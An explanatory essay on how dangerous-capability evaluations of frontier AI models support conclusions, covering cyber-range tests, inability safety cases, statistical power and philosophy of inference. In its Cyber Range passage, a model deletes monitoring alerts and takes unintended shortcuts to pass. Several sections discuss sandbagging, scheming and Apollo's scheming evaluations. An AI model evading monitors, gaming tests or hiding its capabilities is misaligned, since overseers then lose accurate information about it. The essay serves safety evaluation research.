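# How Dangerous-Capability Evaluations Support Conclusions about Frontier Models

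## What these evaluations measure and why a score needs an inference

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help someone do, something that could cause severe harm. The usual subjects are biological and chemical weapons, attacks on computer networks, and AI research that a model carries out on its own. Developers of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose systems of their time), specialist firms, and government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) run these tests before release. People infer from the test score whether the model can do the harmful thing, and they use that conclusion to help decide which safeguards the model gets.

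Evaluators infer conclusions from scores, but few say what kind of inference they are making. They have two main options. They can derive an outcome from the hypothesis that the model has the capability and check whether that outcome occurs, or they can ask which hypothesis best explains the scores. Following a single evaluation from start to finish helps show where either inference enters.

### From a threat to a safeguard

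In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that writes software and works through long tasks with tools. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), which reports the model's safety tests, describes how OpenAI tested the model's skill at cyber-attacks. The company began with a harm scenario, reviewing past incidents that had caused severe harm. It found that each had required three skills: discovering advanced exploits (ways of turning a software flaw into access), automating an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to scale up the damage or stay hidden.

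Testing a model by letting it attack a real bank would be irresponsible, so evaluators use proxy tasks, which are safe, measurable tasks that stand in for the harmful one. OpenAI used three sets, each for a different skill. Capture-the-flag challenges are puzzles in which the solver breaks into a program to recover a hidden string. CVE-Bench contains real flaws in web applications. Cyber Range has 15 scenarios on an emulated network, where the model has to plan a route and chain several weaknesses together. In one scenario, the connection to a captured machine is unstable, and the model must find out by trial and error which channels still work.

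The next component is elicitation, which is the prompting, tools, computing budget and fine-tuning (further training) that evaluators use to bring out a model's best performance. On Cyber Range, the model had 16 trials per scenario and passed if it succeeded at least once. Irregular, an outside security lab that tested nearly the same model on its own challenges, allowed up to 1,000 turns per challenge and restarted the model when it gave up or asked for hints.

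GPT-5.3-Codex passed 12 of the 15 Cyber Range scenarios, while the previous model, GPT-5.2-Codex, passed 8. OpenAI compared its results with its "High" capability threshold. A capability threshold is a level of capability at which a developer's policy requires further safeguards, and "High" covers models that remove existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations. OpenAI describes strong results on all three test sets as "necessary but not sufficient" for this level. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to clear all three, and OpenAI treated it as High because the company could not rule out that it had this capability. OpenAI trained the model to refuse harmful requests, monitored conversations, and required identity checks from people who often used the riskier functions.

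Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), an industry body's survey of its members' practice, describes much the same sequence in general terms. It identifies deciding what level of test performance amounts to a real reduction in the barriers to harm as one of the hardest parts. Every stage also adds a premise. The past incidents have to resemble future ones. The tasks need construct validity, meaning that they measure the capability they are said to measure. Performance has to transfer, or carry over to conditions outside the test, but Cyber Range had no defenders who might have interrupted the model and less clutter than a working network. The elicitation has to come close to what a determined attacker would manage. The conclusion about danger depends on all of these premises, and a score of 12 out of 15 does not establish any of them.

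### Capability and tendency

A capability is what a model would reliably succeed at if someone directed it properly. A tendency, or propensity, is what the model is inclined to do. People often confuse the two, but one can increase while the other decreases.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) compares GPT-6 Astra with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a capability test on 20 recently disclosed, high-severity flaws in V8, a component of web browsers, Astra produced working exploits much more often than Sol. In a separate test, OpenAI gave both models extremely hard or impossible tasks and planted decoys to see whether they would attack the surrounding security infrastructure instead of doing their assignment. Sol pursued the decoys in 56% of tests and Astra in none, so in these tests the model that was better at producing exploits was less inclined to attack targets outside its assignment.

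Most scores mix the two. On one of OpenAI's biology tests, the earlier model GPT-5.2-thinking refused or deflected 30% of the questions, and OpenAI attributed a dip in its score to those refusals. When the company decides whether a model has crossed a threshold, it counts refusals as successes, which amounts to assuming that the model would have answered them all correctly. This almost certainly overstates the model's abilities, but it errs on the side of safety.

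*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026), a paper on measuring propensities, distinguishes them from capabilities more formally. It defines a capability as a hidden property that "explains and predicts success across tasks", and more of it never lowers the chance of success. A propensity has an ideal range. A model can be too cautious or too reckless for a task, so the chance of success rises and then falls as the propensity increases. The definition of capability includes both explanation and prediction, but it doesn't specify which of them an evaluator is relying on when only the scores are available.

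### What it takes for a model to be able to do something

*What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, by the philosophers Harding and Sharadin, is the most careful attempt to say what a capability claim means. Roughly, they argue that a model can do something exactly when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". The scare quotes are theirs, and they spend most of the paper justifying the word's use for a system that may have no intentions.

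They base the account on three demands, illustrated by Kevin, who may or may not be able to tell Ming vases from forgeries. One correct verdict could be luck, so an ability requires reliability. Kevin might also get vases wrong because the room is dark, so poor performance doesn't entail a lack of competence. And even if he gets every vase right, his success would be coincidental if he has memorised these particular vases or if the forgeries in the sample happen to be shabbier.

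For a model, the equivalent of the lighting is the prompt, the method of sampling outputs, and the software around the model, which Harding and Sharadin call background conditions. In their full definition, a model is able to do X if and only if there is some set of background conditions in which the following reliably holds across a range of test questions: if the best explanation of the model's output is that the output is directed at doing X, then the model succeeds at X.

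They offer a behavioural test for the "directed at" clause. Suppose a model is asked for 23 + 34 and outputs 57. If it is adding, changing 23 to 24 should change the output, and rewording the question should not. But suppose the prompt also contained an instruction to output 57 whatever the question. The answer would still be correct, but changing the numbers would not affect it, and "repeating the number in the prompt" would explain the output better than "adding". An evaluator following their protocol discards such outputs and counts successes only among the genuine attempts.

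Under this definition, a model can do X if there is some set of conditions in which it succeeds. An evaluator therefore needs to find only one such set to show that the model can do X, but must rule out success under every set to show that it cannot, and any real protocol tries only several. Refusals are not counted, because the model never attempted the task. Sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance by a model on an evaluation, is excluded for the same reason. If few attempts remain after these exclusions, Harding and Sharadin advise being wary of any verdict.

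The account has a problem with dangerous capabilities when safety training is so thorough that a model never attempts the harmful act under any prompt. The conditional "if it tried, it would succeed" may still be true of that model, even though it seems natural to say the ability is gone. Harding and Sharadin acknowledge the problem and point to an amendment from the literature on human abilities, which requires that the attempt be practically available to the model. They also concede that behaviour alone will never fully settle what an output was directed at, and that evaluators may have to look inside the model. Even so, the account suits this subject well, because it explains why elicitation matters so much and makes a judgement about the best explanation part of the notion of a capability.

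### Why "it can" and "it cannot" both go beyond the score

Two of the Cyber Range scenarios show how much a pass can hide. In one, GPT-5.3-Codex was supposed to crack a faulty piece of encryption. It found the password in a stream of system logs instead. In the other it was supposed to slip past monitoring software. It set off alerts, found a key in a log file, used the key to delete the alerts, and collected the flag. OpenAI closed both loopholes and ran the scenarios again. The model then found the intended flaw in the encryption scenario and failed the monitoring one. So two passes that looked alike had different implications for the skill under test. (Finding passwords in logs is, of course, also something that real intruders do. The passes were evidence of something, just not of what the designers had in mind.)

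Even after a cleaner pass, it is uncertain whether the result would transfer to a real target. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a test on a simulated company network with stronger defences than the institute's earlier ones and no deliberately planted way in. Both Astra models took over the network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the test. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists further caveats from the technical report: no human or AI team was responding to the intrusion, one important Windows protection was off, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the UK's National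 Cyber Security Centre warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation. These caveats all suggest that the score overstates what the models could do in practice. But AISI also noted that better supporting software, a bigger budget or a human steering the model could improve the results.

Failures are no easier to interpret. GPT-5.3-Codex failed one Cyber Range scenario, Leaked Token, in all 16 trials, although an older and generally weaker model had passed it. (The older model is GPT-5.2-Codex in the system card's results but GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in its commentary.) OpenAI had meanwhile patched an unintended vulnerability in that scenario. The older model may have passed by exploiting the vulnerability, or the newer one may have been unlucky, and the score alone doesn't show which.

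The same model completed no scenarios on CyScenarioBench, a test of long, multi-stage operations. This may well reflect a real limit, but the test setup could also have held the model back. When GPT-5.2-Codex earlier scored zero on the same test, Irregular's *Model Evaluation* of that model attributed the failures to unreliable sequencing of techniques. It said that finding the model's upper bound might require different scaffolding (the software that gives a model its tools and manages its work) and other ways of eliciting its abilities. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* of GPT-5.3-Codex adds that the model still offered a notable boost to moderately skilled human operators, so a model that cannot finish an attack by itself can still be dangerous when used by someone who can do the rest.

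### Two ways of reasoning from a score

Predictive inference supports a hypothesis by deriving an outcome from it and checking whether the outcome occurs. The outcome can be a score already on file. It hardly ever follows from the hypothesis alone, though. "This model can attack networks" implies nothing about a test result without auxiliary assumptions such as "the tools worked" and "the model attempted the tasks". OpenAI's rule that strong scores are necessary for the High level can be read as predictive inference, though the company doesn't describe it that way. On this reading, a model at that level would clear all three test sets, so a model that fails one is probably not at that level.

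Explanatory inference, which philosophers also call inference to the best explanation, supports a hypothesis because that hypothesis explains the observed results better than its rivals do. Evaluators list possible explanations for why a model failed some tasks and passed others, then look for details that one explanation accounts for and the others do not. OpenAI reasoned this way, again without using the name, when it traced the dip in a biology score to refusals. Explanatory inference can also draw on prediction. Harding and Sharadin, for example, judge an explanation of a model's output by the predictions it yields about altered inputs.

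Evidence can make a hypothesis more probable without making it probable enough to act on. Suppose that a test result raises the probability that a model can run a destructive attack from 1 in 100 to 1 in 20. The hypothesis is now five times as probable but still very likely false. Whether that is enough to act on depends on the action. It may be ample reason to add safeguards, but it would be a poor reason to announce that the model has the capability. In August 2026, OpenAI said only that it could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", the level above High. The company strengthened its protections and delayed parts of the model's development and release, and on September 1 it concluded that Astra did meet the threshold.

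An inability argument is a claim that a model is safe in some respect because it lacks the capability to cause the harm. It requires stronger evidence, because a low score can make inability more probable and still leave far too much doubt to release the model without safeguards.

### An example with twenty tasks

An invented case makes the two forms easier to compare. An evaluator wants to know whether a model can break into a defended company network and take control of it without human help. She assembles 20 network-attack tasks, each scored as solved or unsolved. Based on earlier work, she expects a model with this capability to solve about 10. The model under test solves 4.

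She can treat the result of 4 solved tasks as a failed prediction. From the hypothesis that the model has the capability, together with her auxiliary assumptions, she expected about 10. The shortfall casts doubt on at least one of those premises. The hypothesis may be wrong, or the tools may not have worked, the model may not have attempted every task, or 10 may have been the wrong number to expect.

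She can also treat the 4 as a result that needs explaining. The model may lack the capability and have solved only the four easiest tasks. It may have the capability but have refused half the suite, been stopped at the same step each time by a broken tool, or been sandbagging. It might also have less skill than the score suggests, if solutions to those four tasks were in its training data. To tell these explanations apart, she has to look beyond the total and find out which tasks the model solved and what happened in the other sixteen.

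## The case for relying on predicted outcomes

The evaluator with 20 network-attack tasks expected about 10 successes and got 4. If she relies on predictive inference, that shortfall is her evidence. Philosophers of science call this the hypothetico-deductive method. Carl Hempel and Karl Popper are its best-known modern defenders, although it goes back to Greek astronomy.

### Deriving an outcome and checking it

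The evaluator derives an outcome, O, from a hypothesis, H, and her auxiliary assumptions, A, then runs a test to see whether O occurs. If it doesn't, H and A can't both be true. If O does occur, H may still be false, since false hypotheses often have true consequences. Hempel held that this result still confirms H to some degree. Popper disagreed, arguing that a hypothesis that survives serious attempts to refute it is still a conjecture, and that we have no more reason to believe it than before the tests.

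Popper's position is hard to use when someone has to decide whether to release a model. Suppose a developer tries hard to show that its model is dangerous and fails. This failure helps with the release decision only if it gives some reason to believe the model is safe. So evaluators need a version of the method in which passing a good test gives a reason for belief, and an account of what makes a test good.

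In the example, the evaluator derives the probability of a low score. If a model with the capability solves each task with probability 0.5, independently of the others, every pattern of solved and unsolved tasks is equally likely. Of the 1,048,576 possible patterns (2 to the power of 20), 6,196 contain four or fewer successes. A capable model would therefore score 4 or lower with probability 0.006, or about once in 170 runs of the suite. A score of 4 doesn't contradict the hypothesis, but it would be very surprising if the hypothesis and all the auxiliary assumptions were true.

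The figure of 0.5 is an auxiliary assumption, and the conclusion is sensitive to it. If a capable model would solve only 40% of these tasks, the probability of four or fewer successes rises to 0.05. At 30% it is 0.24, and the evaluator has only weak evidence that the model lacks the capability. She needs a basis for the expected rate, such as the success rate of people or earlier models that have already shown they can take over a defended network.

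### What makes a test a good one

In *Testing Theoretical Hypotheses*, Giere argues that a test should be judged by how likely it is to lead to the right verdict. A good test would probably lead us to accept a hypothesis if it is true and reject it if it is false. His example of a bad test is tossing a coin and calling the hypothesis true if it lands heads, since the chance of heads is the same whether or not the hypothesis is true.

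His main example is a prize that the French Academy of Sciences offered in 1818 for work on diffraction, the spreading of light around obstacles. Augustin Fresnel entered a wave model that agreed with the known patterns of light behind straight edges. Most of the judges believed light consisted of particles and weren't convinced. One of them, Siméon Poisson, worked out that if Fresnel was right, the shadow of a circular disk should have a bright spot at its centre. Nobody involved seems to have seen such a spot, and Poisson apparently expected there would be none. François Arago ran the experiment, the spot appeared, and Fresnel won the prize.

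Giere thinks the judges were right to treat the two results differently. Fresnel would have rejected any model that didn't reproduce the straight-edge patterns, so the model he submitted was bound to agree with them whether it was right or wrong. The spot had played no part in his choice of model. If the model had been wrong, the disk experiment would probably have shown it.

Giere's account involves two probabilities of error, the chance that a true hypothesis fails the test and the chance that a false one passes. Suppose the evaluator rejects the hypothesis that a model has the capability if it scores 4 or below. A capable model would then fail with probability 0.006. To find the other probability, she has to specify how models without the capability perform. If they solve one task in ten, they score 5 or more with probability 0.04, and both error probabilities are low. But if the tasks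 are easy enough that even these models solve three in ten, they would reach 5 about 76% of the time, so a pass would be very weak evidence of capability.

The philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo makes a similar demand, which she calls severity. Data support a claim only if they agree with it and the test would very probably have turned out worse for the claim if it were false. A score of 4 agrees with the claim that the model cannot take over the network, and a capable model would have scored higher with probability 0.994, so the claim has passed a severe test if the auxiliary assumptions hold. If the evaluator had allowed only ten minutes per task, and capable models usually need an hour, the model might still have scored 4, but the score wouldn't support the claim.

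The use of a conclusion determines how small the error probabilities need to be. Giere remarks that Laplace, another of the judges, may have been convinced that Fresnel was right, but that staking the fortunes of the French nation on that conclusion would have been irrational. Similarly, an evaluator might be justified in publishing the finding that a model lacks a capability before anyone is justified in removing the safeguards because of it.

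### Does it matter which came first?

The story of the bright spot suggests that predicting a result counts for more than fitting a theory to it afterwards, which philosophers call accommodation. In *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, Dellsén (2025) says that a hypothesis accommodates data if its author built it to fit them, and predicts data if it fits them without having been built to. By this definition, a theory can predict data that were already known. Astronomers knew about the odd motion of Mercury's orbit long before Einstein, but his theory of relativity still counts as predicting it because he seemingly didn't use that motion to construct the theory.

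Dellsén reads Giere as holding the extreme view that data give no support to a hypothesis built to fit them, and points out that this has an absurd consequence. Suppose a hypothesis has correctly predicted many results, and a scientist then modifies it to fit one more while still fitting the rest. She built the improved hypothesis to fit all the results, so on the extreme view it has no support, while the worse hypothesis it replaced has plenty.

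Most philosophers now hold the weaker view that successful prediction is a sign of some other virtue. Peter Lipton's version concerns fudging, because a scientist who already knows which results she has to reach is tempted to bend the theory or the auxiliary assumptions to reach them. Hitchcock and Sober, in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, attribute the problem to overfitting, which happens when a hypothesis follows the accidents of one data set so closely that it does badly on the next. They suggest that accommodation is a defective method only when the scientist does nothing to guard against overfitting.

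Both worries apply to capability evaluations. The evaluator might notice that all four solved tasks involve web servers and conclude that the model can attack web servers but not the rest of a company network. This conclusion fits her data perfectly, but the 20 tasks differ in so many ways that she could probably have found a description to fit almost any four of them. She can test the conclusion by writing new web-server tasks. It would be worse if she saw the score of 4 and only then decided that a capable model should have solved 12.

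Dellsén also argues that accommodation has an advantage over prediction, because nobody can have doctored the data to suit a hypothesis that came later. Someone who has announced a prediction has a motive to doctor the data so that it comes true. Dellsén isn't writing about AI, but the same concern applies to a developer that tells investors its next model will stay below a threshold and then runs the tests itself. A prediction is more convincing when someone else collects the scores.

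### The inability argument

When a developer or evaluator says that a model is safe because it scored badly, the reasoning can usually be read as predictive inference. AISI's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments* says the inability argument is implicit whenever capability evaluations are used to show that a system is safe. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) present the template in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, a joint work of AISI and the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). They make the argument explicit as a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting.

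The argument starts from a risk model consisting of an attacker, a type of attack and a target. In the worked example, an AI system helps a technical non-expert find and exploit software flaws in critical national infrastructure with the skill of a "cybersecurity apprentice", the next tier of attacker. Developers should test at least the easiest risk models, those that require the least sophisticated capabilities, because a system that can't enable those is unlikely to enable harder ones. Evaluators then run two sets of capture-the-flag tasks based on the risk model, one for discovering flaws and one for exploiting them, each with a threshold score.

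Goemans and colleagues don't mention the hypothetico-deductive method, but the core of their template has its form:

1. If the system could give the attacker this much help, it would score above the threshold on the proxy tasks.
2. It doesn't score above the threshold.
3. Therefore it can't give the attacker this much help.

The argument is valid, so anyone who doubts the conclusion must doubt a premise, usually the conditional in step 1. Goemans and colleagues build this conditional into their definition of adequacy. They call proxy tasks adequate if failing to beat the threshold implies that the risk model is of no concern. Most of the template is about how a developer could show that its tasks meet this standard. Experts can judge whether the tasks resemble the steps of a real attack. Experiments can establish how non-experts and apprentices perform using only internet search, so that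 the threshold is set in the right place. To support the claim that the score reflects the system's best effort, evaluators should keep improving prompts, tools and fine-tuning until they see no more spurious failures and further work brings little gain.

The template also lists "defeaters", which are ways the argument could fail. Evaluators under commercial pressure might pick tasks that the system happens to be bad at. A hostile state might fine-tune the system on its own private collection of software flaws, which the evaluators can't do. Some premises also have no supporting evidence. For example, the template explicitly assumes that poor elicitation and sandbagging are the only important reasons why a score might understate a system's capabilities.

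Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes a case where evaluators have to rely heavily on a predicted outcome. They can't watch an amateur build a bioweapon with AI, but they can check whether a model helps people pass a multiple-choice test on making a pathogen. The test is only informative if performance on it is highly correlated with the harmful capability. A failing result shows that a model lacks the capability only if every dangerous model would pass. It doesn't matter much if some harmless models pass too.

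Goemans and colleagues also acknowledge that their claims are binary, so each counts as true once the developer has supported it. A developer who is 95% sure of each of ten independent premises should be only about 60% sure that all ten are true. Goemans and colleagues suggest attaching probabilities to the claims in future work.

For a very weak system, the premises can be badly wrong without changing the conclusion. *Safety Cases* (2024) gives GPT-2, a language model from 2019, as an example of a system that is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. It recommends that developers show a large margin of safety, since better scaffolding could make a model more dangerous after release. AISI likewise says that confidence in the inability argument should fall as scores approach the threshold. The argument is therefore weakest for models near the threshold, which are the ones people most want to apply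 it to.

### How many failures show that a capability is absent

Even if every auxiliary assumption is true, a model can fail a handful of trials by luck. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent* (2026), calculate how many failures are needed to make luck an unlikely explanation. Their test is one-sided, so it looks only for evidence that the success rate is below a safety threshold, p₀, which the evaluator chooses first. She provisionally assumes that the model's true success rate is at least p₀, then runs n independent trials and counts k successes. She may conclude that the true rate is below p₀ only if a model with a success rate of p₀ would be very unlikely to succeed k times or fewer.

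A model with success rate p₀ fails n times in a row with probability (1 − p₀)ⁿ. If p₀ is 1% and n is 299, this probability is 4.95%, just under the usual limit of 5%. So an evaluator who sees no successes needs at least 299 trials to say, with 95% confidence, that the model's success rate is below 1%. If she sees one success, she needs at least 473 trials.

| Trials, all failed | Success rates excluded at 95% confidence |
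|---|---|
| 16 | above 17% |
| 20 | above 14% |
| 100 | above 3% |
| 299 | above 1% |
| 2,995 | above 0.1% |

GPT-5.3-Codex failed the Leaked Token scenario in all 16 of its trials, but a model that succeeds 17% of the time would still have about a 1 in 20 chance of failing all 16. Whether 17% is low enough depends on how many attempts an attacker gets. If failures have no consequences and nobody notices them, an attacker who makes 300 attempts has a 95% chance of at least one success with a model that succeeds only 1% of the time.

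Bukkapatnam and Karuturi add two refinements. The first is a sequential test, in which the evaluator checks the evidence as it comes in and stops once it is strong enough. If the capability is absent, this takes up to 40% fewer trials on average for the same guarantees. The second is a set of corrections for testing many capabilities at once, because an evaluator who accepts a 5% risk of error on each of ten capabilities runs a much higher risk of getting at least one wrong. The standard Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by ten, which raises the number of trials from 299 to 528.

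They then applied these tools to published data and found that several widely cited evaluations with negative findings were statistically underpowered for the thresholds implied by their own policy claims. The evaluators had run too few trials to have a good chance of establishing what they claimed, even if it was true. The models may still have lacked the capabilities, but the reports were weaker evidence of that than they seemed.

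However, more trials reduce only the error due to chance. If the prompt is poor, 299 runs give a precise estimate of how the model does with that prompt, but not of how it would do with a better one. The bound also covers only tasks like the ones in the test. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) points out that a model that answers 60% of a standard question set correctly will probably do about as well on more questions from that set, but real-world tasks don't come from such a set.

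### Putting predictions on the record

If predicted results deserve special weight, evaluators should be able to show that they made the predictions beforehand. In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) argues that researchers should publicly commit to their hypotheses, methods and analysis before they collect data. She is writing about behavioural experiments that use AI agents in place of human participants, but capability evaluations involve many of the same choices.

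Her example of the problem is anchoring, the tendency of an irrelevant number to pull people's estimates towards it. She simulated an anchoring experiment on language models in 2,430 versions, varying factors such as the model family, the system prompt, the content of the questions and the treatment of outliers. The measured effect ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. A researcher could have picked out a few versions and written a respectable-looking report of human-like anchoring, no anchoring, or the reverse.

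In her template, Vaccaro asks for exact model versions, settings, the full text of the prompts, and rules for handling refusals. She also asks how many prompts and models the researcher tried beforehand. That question is aimed at researchers who explore until something works and then preregister only the final version. She concedes that some of them will lie, but a public record makes lying riskier. Other researchers have objected that preregistration is pointless when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that the low cost is the problem, because researchers can easily keep searching for the result they want.

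This is harder to apply to dangerous capabilities, because an evaluator who commits to one prompt will probably under-elicit the model. She is supposed to keep looking for ways to raise the score. Vaccaro allows for staged designs, in which the researcher fixes the rules for later decisions instead of the decisions themselves. An evaluator could state in advance how long she will keep improving the prompts and tools, what gain would be too small to justify continuing, and which unseen tasks she will use for the final score. She could then search as hard as she liked, but she couldn't choose to stop when the results suited her.

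In *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, a GovAI proposal, Chan suggests testing how well evaluators can predict a model's behaviour. Suppose a developer submits a model and its test results to a regulator. The regulator writes a new and more varied set of tests of the same kind, and puts the developer in a monitored environment where it can't run them. The regulator describes the new tests in detail, asks the developer to predict whether the model will succeed at each one, then runs the tests and compares the results with the predictions. A developer that can't predict how its model behaves on slightly different tasks probably can't predict how it will behave in the real world either, so the regulator might demand more testing or block the release. Goemans and colleagues mention such prediction evaluations as possible support for the claim that the proxy tasks are representative.

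Chan says that a developer with close to 50% accuracy on these yes-or-no questions understands its model poorly. That benchmark can be too generous, because if the model fails 90% of the new tests, a developer who answers "no" every time gets 90% right without understanding anything. Chan also suggests comparing the developer with a control group that knows only basic facts, such as the model's size and the computing power used to train it, which handles this problem better. He acknowledges reasons not to use predictions at all. Running a wider range of tests might be simpler, and perhaps nobody can predict the results very well.

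### Predictions that did badly

Apollo Research, a firm that specialises in evaluating AI systems for deception, has retrospectively checked some of its own evaluations in this way. In May 2024 it built "precursor" tests to measure skills that a model would need before it could scheme, meaning covertly work against its developers or users. In December 2024 it published tests of scheming itself. If the precursors worked as an early warning, no model should do well on the scheming tests while doing badly on the precursors.

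Apollo Research's *Our scheming precursor evals had limited predictive power* (2025) reports how 22 models did on both the precursor and the scheming evaluations, with 100 runs of each evaluation per model. The precursor evaluations tested reasoning about oneself and about what others know. In one, the model has to write an email containing a certain word, but a filter scrambles that word in its output, so it has to notice and disable the filter. In the scheming evaluations, a model with a goal discovers that its developers or users want something else. Every task had easy, medium and hard versions, with fewer hints in the harder ones.

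Apollo Research looked for pairs of thresholds that would have worked as an alarm, meaning that no model scoring below the precursor threshold scored above the scheming threshold. It tried 100 pairs for each level of difficulty. Some pairs missed few models, but often for trivial reasons, such as a scheming threshold of 0.85 that hardly any model could exceed. Many of the more useful pairs did miss models. Precursor scores also explained little of the variation in scheming scores. The easy versions were somewhat useful predictors, while the hard ones were neutral or misleading. Apollo called this level of reliability clearly insufficient for high-stakes decisions and recommended testing directly for the capability of interest wherever possible.

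This research note covers a small set of tests, and Apollo warns against drawing broad conclusions from it. It is still one of the few cases in which an evaluator has gone back to check whether one set of results predicted another. A real forecast in May 2024 would have been harder, because nobody could have known then which part of the later suite would be easiest to predict.

### When a prediction fails, which premise is wrong?

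Apollo's prediction failed, but it isn't obvious what the failure refutes. Perhaps scheming doesn't require the skills that the precursors measured. Apollo mostly attributes the failure to the hard tasks, which tended to depend on a single unexpected insight. For example, a model's output is so rarely altered that even a very capable model may never check for this, and so score zero. The scheming tests may also explain the failure, since they measured a mixture of models' abilities and inclinations. Their correlation with general capability was only 0.41, compared with 0.82 for the precursors.

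The physicist and philosopher Pierre Duhem described this problem in the early twentieth century. Scientists always test a hypothesis together with assumptions about their instruments and much else, so a failed prediction shows only that the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is false, not which.

In the 20-task example, one false auxiliary assumption can make a low score much more likely. Suppose that ten of the tasks require a scanning tool that is broken. A capable model can then solve only the other ten, each with probability 0.5, so it scores 4 or fewer with probability 0.38 instead of 0.006. A score that seemed to rule out the capability would therefore be unsurprising from a capable model.

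Defenders of the predictive view can answer that auxiliary assumptions have consequences too, so evaluators can test them separately. An evaluator can run the scanner by hand or, better still, give the same test to a model known to have the capability. If that model solves 11 tasks, the tools and time limits are probably fine, and 10 was a reasonable number to expect. Mayo treats this kind of checking as part of a good inquiry, so an evaluation is incomplete until the evaluator can trace a surprising score to its source.

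This answer works well for everything the two models have in common, but less well for assumptions about the model under test. The prompts may suit the known model better, and only the new one may be refusing or sandbagging. The assumption that elicitation was adequate is particularly hard to check because people keep finding better methods after a model's release. After GPT-3's release, for example, people discovered that it performed far better on many tasks if it wrote out its reasoning first. An evaluator can compare her elicitation with the best methods of the time, but not with methods that don't exist yet.

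### When a prediction succeeds, which hypothesis gets the credit?

Greek astronomers knew that sun-centred and earth-centred models could predict the same observations. A successful prediction therefore seems to support every hypothesis that implies it, however absurd. It would even support a true hypothesis with an arbitrary falsehood added, because the combination still implies the prediction.

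Giere replies that this objection only works against a crude version of the method. A correct prediction is weak evidence for a hypothesis unless the prediction would probably have failed if the hypothesis were false. If someone had repeated Fresnel's straight-edge experiment, the result would have agreed with his model but added little support for it, because everyone already knew what the pattern would be. Similarly, an evaluator might predict that a slightly updated AI model will fail the tests its predecessor failed last month. She will probably be right whatever explains the earlier failures.

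A low score is what evaluators would expect if the model lacks the capability, but a broken tool, a refusal or sandbagging would also produce one. Evaluators should therefore look for a prediction that differs between these explanations. If the model failed because it can't exploit software flaws, telling it where the flaw is should make little difference, whereas a model that only failed to find the flaw should now succeed. If the model failed because it refused, a version without refusal training should score higher. To detect sandbagging, Goemans and colleagues suggest fine-tuning the model on successful solutions. They expect that a scheming model couldn't keep hiding its capabilities through this training, so its performance would jump suddenly. They admit that the method can fail, for example if the model has its own way of solving the tasks and can't learn the one that the evaluators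 demonstrate.

So evaluators can often design a prediction that separates two hypotheses, but they have to think of both hypotheses first. Giere asks only for a reasonable estimate of how likely a false hypothesis was to pass the test, not a list of every possible rival. The judges of Fresnel's model could make that estimate because they had seen plenty of plausible models of light fail. Evaluators have no comparable record of AI models that hid a dangerous capability. Adding more tasks of the same kind won't make up for this, since a model that deliberately fails 20 of them can just as easily fail 2,000.

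## The case for relying on the best explanation of the scores

An evaluator who uses explanatory inference starts by looking for the cause of a score. She gathers the hypotheses that would account for it, compares them, and accepts the best one if it is good enough. If she only counted failures, she might never learn what caused them.

### What makes an explanation the best one

The philosopher Gilbert Harman introduced the phrase "inference to the best explanation" in 1965. In his view, if one hypothesis would explain the evidence better than any other, we may infer that it is true. *Abductive Reasoning in Science* (Dellsén 2024) gives the example of smoking. Smokers get lung cancer more often than non-smokers. That could be a coincidence, or cancer could somehow cause smoking, as the statistician R. A. Fisher proposed when he suggested that lung cancer might cause an irritation that leads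 people to smoke. But the hypothesis that smoking causes cancer explains the difference much better than either.

Dellsén thinks comparing explanations improves on the simple form of the predictive method, which can't rule out a hypothesis with an arbitrary falsehood attached. Such a hypothesis is needlessly complicated, so it is usually a worse explanation than its rivals. A hypothesis can also explain an event without implying that it will happen. Suppose a new geological theory gives an earthquake next week a 0.1% chance, and every other theory gives it less than 0.00001%. If the earthquake happens, it counts in favour of the new theory, even though nobody could have deduced from the theory that it would happen.

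Philosophers usually judge explanations by a list of virtues. A hypothesis has more scope if it explains more phenomena, and it is simpler, in the sense that matters most here, if it posits fewer new things. It is precise if it explains why we got this result and not a slightly different one, and plausible if it fits what we already know. These virtues can conflict, and nobody has a unit for measuring how much simplicity makes up for a loss of scope.

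Peter Lipton, in *Inference to the Best Explanation*, says that defining the best explanation as the likeliest would be uninformative, like saying that great chefs cook the tastiest meals. He proposes that scientists look for the "loveliest" explanation, the one that would give the most understanding if it were true, and use loveliness as a guide to likeliness. Dellsén cites a counterexample from Elliott. We can see very distant stars, and the usual explanation is that the universe is about 13.8 billion years old, so their light has had time to reach us. A creationist might say that the universe is under 10,000 years old and that light used to travel much faster. Either explanation, if true, would make it perfectly understandable that we can see the stars, but the creationist's conflicts with much of what we know, so fit with background knowledge has to count too.

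Some virtues of a hypothesis, such as testability, make it convenient but no likelier to be true. Scope, the range of facts a hypothesis explains, is more plausibly a sign of truth. Darwin supported natural selection with facts about geography, anatomy and fossils, and argued that a false theory would hardly explain such different things so well. Dellsén accepts that scope indicates truth only under certain conditions, but they often hold. When they do, an evaluator has more reason to believe an explanation of the total score, the transcripts and the results on other test sets than an explanation of the total score alone.

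### Explaining 4 out of 20

Cabrera describes a common four-step form of the inference. Applied to the model that solved 4 of 20 network-attack tasks, it runs:

1. The model solved 4 of the 20 tasks.
2. If the model lacked the capability, that would explain the score.
3. No competing hypothesis would explain the score better.
4. So the evaluator is justified in believing that the model lacks the capability, rather than any competing hypothesis.

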